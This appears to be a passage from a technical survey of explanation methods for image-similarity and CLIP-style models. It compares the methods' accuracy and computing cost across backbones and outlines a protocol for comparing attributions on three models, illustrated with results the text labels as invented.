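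The pointing game with four photographs in one image gives a mixed picture of the methods. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/32, where a random map scores 0.25:

| Method | One object in the caption | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAME, a later version of attention relevance | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

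The first-order methods, GAME and Grad-ECLIP, fall close to the random score as the caption names more objects. Of the two second-order methods, FIxLIP does better when the caption names one object, and integrated Jacobians do better when it names several.

FIxLIP is clearly better than the other methods at predicting the scores of randomly masked inputs. Their predictions have a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the real scores. But this test favours FIxLIP, because FIxLIP fits its coefficients to scores from inputs masked in the same way.

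Baniecki and colleagues also ran FIxLIP on SigLIP and SigLIP-2, including models with a 16 by 16 grid of patches. They did not try the gradient methods on these models, because the available code was written for CLIP. On CLIP ViT-B/16, the code for integrated Jacobians ran out of memory when captions had more than 24 tokens. FIxLIP also became less accurate as the number of patches grew.

Its coefficients explain the cosine similarity multiplied by a constant that each model learns in training, about 100 for CLIP, 117 for SigLIP and 112 for SigLIP-2. Comparing their sum with the unscaled cosine would therefore produce a very large inefficiency on every model.

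FIxLIP hides image patches by setting them to zero after colour normalisation, which amounts to painting them an average colour, but it hides words by excluding them from attention. Patches could be excluded in the same way, since attention can operate on any number of tokens. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer would then need no filler colour, though it might still respond oddly to an image with most of its patches missing.

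Applying FIxLIP to two photographs would require fitting more pairs of parts than applying it to an image and a caption. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, while two such images have 76,636. Baniecki and colleagues reduce the number for ViT-B/16 either by keeping only the 72 most important parts or by fitting only the pairs that join a patch to a word. For two photographs, the second approach would mean fitting only the 38,416 pairs that join a patch of one to a patch of the other.

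## What does it cost to make explanations portable across models?

The most obvious drawback of portable explanations is computing time. Hamilton and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on four backbones without using their internals, but each heatmap took 5,000 evaluations of the similarity score, whereas Grad-CAM takes one evaluation and its gradient. Some ways of moving a method between models need less computation, but they require knowing more about each network or changing it.

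### Evaluations per explanation

These are the counts for one pair of images with the settings of the 2022 comparison:

| Method | Evaluations | What each evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | Backbone and head, then the gradient |
| IG SAM | About 100 | Head and its gradient |
| SBSM | About 4,800 | Backbone and head |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP | 5,000 | Backbone and head |
| Second-order SBSM, LIME, Kernel SHAP | 20,000 | Backbone on both images, and head |
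| Second-order IG SAM, Kernel SAM | 40,000 | Head |

SBSM's 20-pixel window, moving 3 pixels at a time, has 69 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, or 4,761 in all.

ResNet50 performs about 4 billion multiplications on a 224 by 224 image. Kernel SAM reruns only the head, which processes about 100,000 feature values, so running the head 5,000 times takes less arithmetic than one more pass through the backbone. Hamilton and colleagues could also process 1,280 altered feature maps at once, compared with 64 altered images.

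The saving in time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because the software still has to copy the feature maps and fit the regression. For second-order Kernel SAM, the regression is the larger task. Two 7 by 7 grids have 98 positions and 4,753 pairs of positions. Fitting a coefficient for each position and pair to 40,000 samples by ordinary least squares takes about a trillion operations, the equivalent of roughly 200 passes through ResNet50.

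The saving in compute also shrinks when the feature map comes from an earlier layer, as it must in a transformer that compares class tokens. If the user alters the tokens entering the eleventh of 12 blocks, each sample reruns the last two blocks, or about a sixth of the network, so 5,000 samples take about as much compute as 830 full passes.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers. On one GPU, Grad-CAM took an average of 26.5 milliseconds per image, RISE 670, LIME 1,488 and a sliding window 11,011. Methods that use gradients can also be slow. Integrated gradients on pixels took 480 milliseconds because it reruns the whole network at every step. At these speeds, explaining a shortlist of 35 images, the size *PRISM* uses, would take about a second with Grad-CAM and 52 seconds with LIME.

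Fewer samples save time but make the map noisier. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, adapted RISE to measure which parts of an image bring its vector closer to another vector. Across maps made with different random masks, the average standard deviation of a pixel fell from 0.14 with 100 masks to 0.06 with 500 and 0.03 with 2,000, so halving the noise takes four times as many masks. They chose 1,000 as their default but warn that other images and models may need a different number. The number of masks that suits one backbone could therefore leave another's map too noisy to compare.

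### Three routes to portability

Methods that only query the model need no knowledge of the network, but they don't show its features. If the explanations for two backbones both attribute similarity to the wallpaper, the scores don't show whether one backbone responds to its colour and the other to its pattern. The user would have to test that with new alterations, such as recolouring the wallpaper. Someone with access to the feature maps could look for the channels that respond.

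The map also depends on how much of the image each mask keeps. Meijer and Bos used CLIP to compare a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". The map highlighted the wheels when masks kept at most 10% of the image, and the body of the car when they kept between 20% and 90%.

They also had to change how RISE uses the scores. RISE weights each mask by the model's output, but the distances between vectors typically differed by less than 0.0001, which made the weights almost equal. Their method instead ranks the masked images by distance and builds the map from the nearest 10% and the farthest 10%. Ranking helps with portability because multiplying all of a model's distances by 100 leaves the map unchanged, but the coefficients no longer measure how much of the score each region accounts for.

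To give every model the same interface, a programmer writes one function for each model that turns an image into a grid of vectors and another that turns the grid into a score. Kernel SAM can then run the same code on all of them, but each model still needs a spatial grid, and the programmer has to choose which layer to take it from.

Nishankar and colleagues had to make an exception even for Grad-CAM, which places fewer requirements on the head. They used the final feature map on seven of their eight networks. On the eighth, ViT-B/16, only the class token reaches the output, so they took the features from the start of the last block instead.

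Grad-CAM can also perform poorly on a model whose final grid has the right shape. EfficientViT, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation, ends in a 7 by 7 grid like ResNet-50's. On the larger version of EfficientViT, Grad-CAM placed only 27% of its heatmap inside the object's outline, compared with 58% on ResNet-50 and 18% for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to attention that lets every position draw on the whole image. They found that the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across positions as in Swin, another transformer, but they measured this on only 20 images.

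One option is to derive the method again for each architecture. AttnLRP extends LRP to attention layers, but its published rules covered only one of the seven transformers in the benchmark, ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues reported no AttnLRP results for the other six instead of using generic rules. The LRP code in Captum, a widely used explanation library, failed on every network in the benchmark because each contained a layer it didn't support.

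New propagation rules can make an explanation method run on another architecture, but they take work to write and make comparisons between models harder. If an explanation of Swin uses different rules from an explanation of ViT-B/16, any difference between the maps may come from the rules.

### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Nishankar and colleagues found that it is risky to pick the best explanation method on ResNet-50 and use it on every other backbone. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the explanation's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, the correlation was 0.17, and Grad-CAM's success rate fell from 98% to 55%, which is below the roughly 61% that a random pixel achieves. LIME varied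 less, from 80% to 94% across the eight networks.

Part of the low correlation may come from the test. On ResNet-50, eight of eleven methods succeeded at least 92% of the time, so tiny differences determined their ranking. The networks also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

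In the 2022 comparison, by contrast, the nine methods rank in nearly the same order of faithfulness on Pascal VOC across all four backbones. Rank correlations calculated from the published scores are above 0.95 for every pair of backbones. But those backbones are all convolutional, and the test measures changes in a similarity score rather than whether a map finds an object. Nishankar and colleagues also measured a form of faithfulness, but the averages were all between −0.072 and 0.085, too close together to rank the methods. It is therefore unclear whether the faithfulness ranking would stay the same if the methods were applied to transformers instead of convolutional similarity models.

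An average over models can hide this kind of failure. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* reports how well its explanations fit the similarity scores, averaged over all its vision models and ten runs, so the result could be good even if the fit were poor on one model.

### Changing the model to suit the explanation

A developer can train the model to be easier to explain instead of adapting the explanation method, but this may change the model's search results. The table shows Recall@1, the percentage of queries whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class. CUB contains images of birds, Cars196 contains images of cars, and SOP stands for Stanford Online Products.

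| Change | Training setup and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss for Grad-CAM | Siamese, CUB | 65.9 | 64.2 |
| Similarity mining | Siamese, CUB | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Similarity mining | Triplet, CUB | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| Similarity mining | Quadruplet, CUB | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| AVSL | Margin loss, CUB | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| AVSL | Margin loss, Cars196 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| AVSL | Margin loss, SOP | 72.4 | 76.8 |
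| AVSL | ProxyAnchor loss, CUB | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| AVSL | ProxyAnchor loss, Cars196 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| AVSL | ProxyAnchor loss, SOP | 78.4 | 79.6 |

The first row shows the fall of 1.7 percentage points that Zheng and colleagues report as "1.7%". They added a classification loss to a Siamese ResNet50 only so that Grad-CAM would have a classification output to explain. This was one model on one dataset, and the table gives no variation between training runs. The classification loss was unnecessary, because Grad-CAM can use the similarity score directly. The result is a reason not to add a classifier just to get an explanation, but it doesn't show that using Grad-CAM generally reduces performance.

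Similarity mining, their own training method, uses VESM's heatmaps to make the model look for more evidence. During training, it erases the highlighted regions from an anchor, a matching image and a non-matching image, then computes their vectors again. With stars marking the vectors of the erased images, the total loss for triplets is

$$L=L_{ml}+\gamma\,\Bigl|\,\lVert f^{a*}-f^{p*}\rVert-\lVert f^{a*}-f^{n*}\rVert\,\Bigr|$$

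Here L_ml is the usual similarity loss and γ is the weight of the new term, which is 0.25 in the comparison with Grad-CAM. If the anchor is 0.5 from its match and 0.9 from the non-match after erasing, the new term is 0.4γ. It reaches zero when the two distances are equal, meaning that what remains of the images no longer separates the match from the non-match.

All three kinds of model improved by 1.7 to 1.9 points. (Zheng and colleagues give 68.3 for the Siamese model in one table and 67.7 in another. The table above uses the lower figure, from the comparison of all three models.) When Grad-CAM's maps were used for the erasing instead, the result fell further, from 64.2 to 63.4. On CUHK03, a person re-identification dataset, similarity mining reached 74.5%, about 3 points above the best competing method, but on Market-1501 it reached 94.4%, below the best result of 95.7%.

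Better retrieval doesn't show that the heatmaps became more accurate. The new term would also be zero if a map highlighted the entire image, because three fully erased images are alike. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, training makes the maps more extensive, which they interpret as finding the relevant regions more completely. Blurring tests on the models before and after training would be better evidence.

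Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attributable Visual Similarity Learning*, changed how the model computes the score. Their method, AVSL, takes features from three depths of a ResNet50 and turns each into a vector of 512 entries. The squared difference between two images in entry i at level l is δ_i^l. Each entry also has a heatmap, and the method treats the entry as unreliable if that heatmap is too uniform. It then replaces part of the unreliable difference with differences from the level below:

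$$\hat\delta_i^{\,l}=p_i^l\,\delta_i^l+(1-p_i^l)\sum_j\tilde\omega_{ij}^l\,\hat\delta_j^{\,l-1}$$

The reliability p is between 0 and 1, and the weights ω̃ are larger for lower-level entries whose heatmaps overlap with this entry's. For example, if p is 0.75, an entry with a difference of 0.04 and a weighted average of 0.08 from the lower level has a corrected difference of 0.05, of which 0.03 comes from the entry itself and 0.02 from the lower level. The overall distance is the sum of the corrected differences at the top level, so the contributions of all the entries add up exactly to this distance.

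These contributions are assigned to entries rather than regions, so the user looks at an entry's heatmap to see where it responds. Zhang and colleagues report that some of these heatmaps are unrecognisable.

AVSL improved Recall@1 in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 4.4 points. But most of the gain on Cars196 doesn't depend on the explanation. Joining the vectors from the three levels alone raised the ProxyAnchor result from 87.7 to 90.6, and the full method added another 0.9.

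AVSL also makes search take more computation. Its reliabilities depend on both images being compared, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour search over stored vectors can't rank the results. Zhang and colleagues compute a matrix of similarities between all the samples, which grows with the square of the number of samples. On SOP, a 24-gigabyte GPU couldn't hold all the similarities that the ProxyAnchor loss needs, so they simplified the loss. They tested AVSL only on ResNet50.

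Both methods produce a new model. Their explanations can't tell a shop why the model it already uses made a particular match.

### Explaining the same pairs on three backbones

Suppose a shop wants to know whether ResNet50, DenseNet121 and DINOv2 match photographs of chairs for the same reasons. A fair comparison would go as follows:

1. Choose the pairs without using any of the three models, for example by taking two photographs of the same product.
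2. Crop each photograph once, and turn off any further cropping by the models' own software.
3. Decide in advance which vector to use from each model.
4. Divide one photograph into the same 12 regions for every model and leave the other photograph whole.
5. Fill hidden regions with a blurred copy, score every combination of visible regions, and calculate the Shapley values.
6. Record the sum of the credits beside v(N) − v(∅).
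7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with an average colour as the background.

Twelve regions give 4,096 combinations, fewer than the 5,000 evaluations of the 2022 comparison, so the Shapley values are exact and random sampling can't cause any difference between the maps. The drawback is that the regions are coarse. Three models and two backgrounds require about 24,600 altered images per pair.

*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), a comparison of 13 backbones on near-identical objects, shows why steps 2 and 3 matter. The standard software for DINOv2 resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which discards about 23% of a square photograph. C-RADIOv3, also in the comparison, keeps the whole image. With these defaults, an explanation of DINOv2 could give a region at the edge no credit only because the crop removed it. For its vector, the paper uses the model's released embedding if there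 is one and otherwise the average of its patch tokens, a rule set before any results were available.

The shop should apply the masks and the blur to the cropped photograph, before each model resizes it. Otherwise a 25-pixel blur would be weaker on a model with larger inputs. These invented results combine the regions into three objects:

| Backbone | Background | v(N) | v(∅) | Sum of credits | Chair | Wallpaper | Floor |
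|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Blur | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ResNet50 | Average colour | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| DenseNet121 | Blur | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| DenseNet121 | Average colour | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | Blur | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | Average colour | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

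Most of the attribution falls on the chair for ResNet50 and on the wallpaper for DenseNet121, whichever background the shop uses. The method and its settings are the same, so this difference comes from the models.

With the blurred background, the chair gets twice as much credit for DINOv2 as for ResNet50, but 70% of the total for both. The amounts differ because blurring the whole photograph lowers DINOv2's score by 0.60 and ResNet50's by only 0.30. Without v(N) and v(∅), the shop might conclude that DINOv2 relies more on the chair.

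Using the average colour as the background instead of a blur moves most of DINOv2's credit to the wallpaper. The shop therefore can't claim that DINOv2 relies mainly on the chair without saying which background it used. A blur keeps most of the wallpaper's colour, so DINOv2 may be matching that colour. The shop could test this by recolouring the wallpaper in one photograph.

To find differences caused by the method, the shop keeps the same model and changes only the method. Suppose Grad-CAM on ResNet50 attributes most of this pair's score to the wallpaper, with coefficients that sum to 12. The model and photographs are the same, so the disagreement with the Shapley values comes from the switch to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's coefficients also can't be amounts of similarity, because they sum to 12 while the score difference is 0.30. Comparing Grad-CAM on ResNet50 with Shapley values on DenseNet121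 would mix differences caused by the method with differences caused by the model.

For methods that use feature maps, the shop should add up the credits within each region instead of averaging them. DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, about five times as many cells as ResNet50's grid, and only adding preserves the total credit.

A copy of each model with shuffled weights is a useful control. If its maps resemble those of the trained model, agreement between backbones may come from the photographs or the masks. Meijer and Bos ran this test on VGG16. The correlation with the original map stayed between −0.27 and 0.30 as they shuffled more and more layers, starting from either end, but it was 0.92 when they shuffled only the fourth layer. The control should therefore have all its layers shuffled.

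A difference between trained models may still be unrelated to their architectures. DINOv2, for example, was trained without labels and on a different image collection from the other two. To separate the effects of architecture and training, the shop would need at least two architectures, each trained in the same two ways on the same data.
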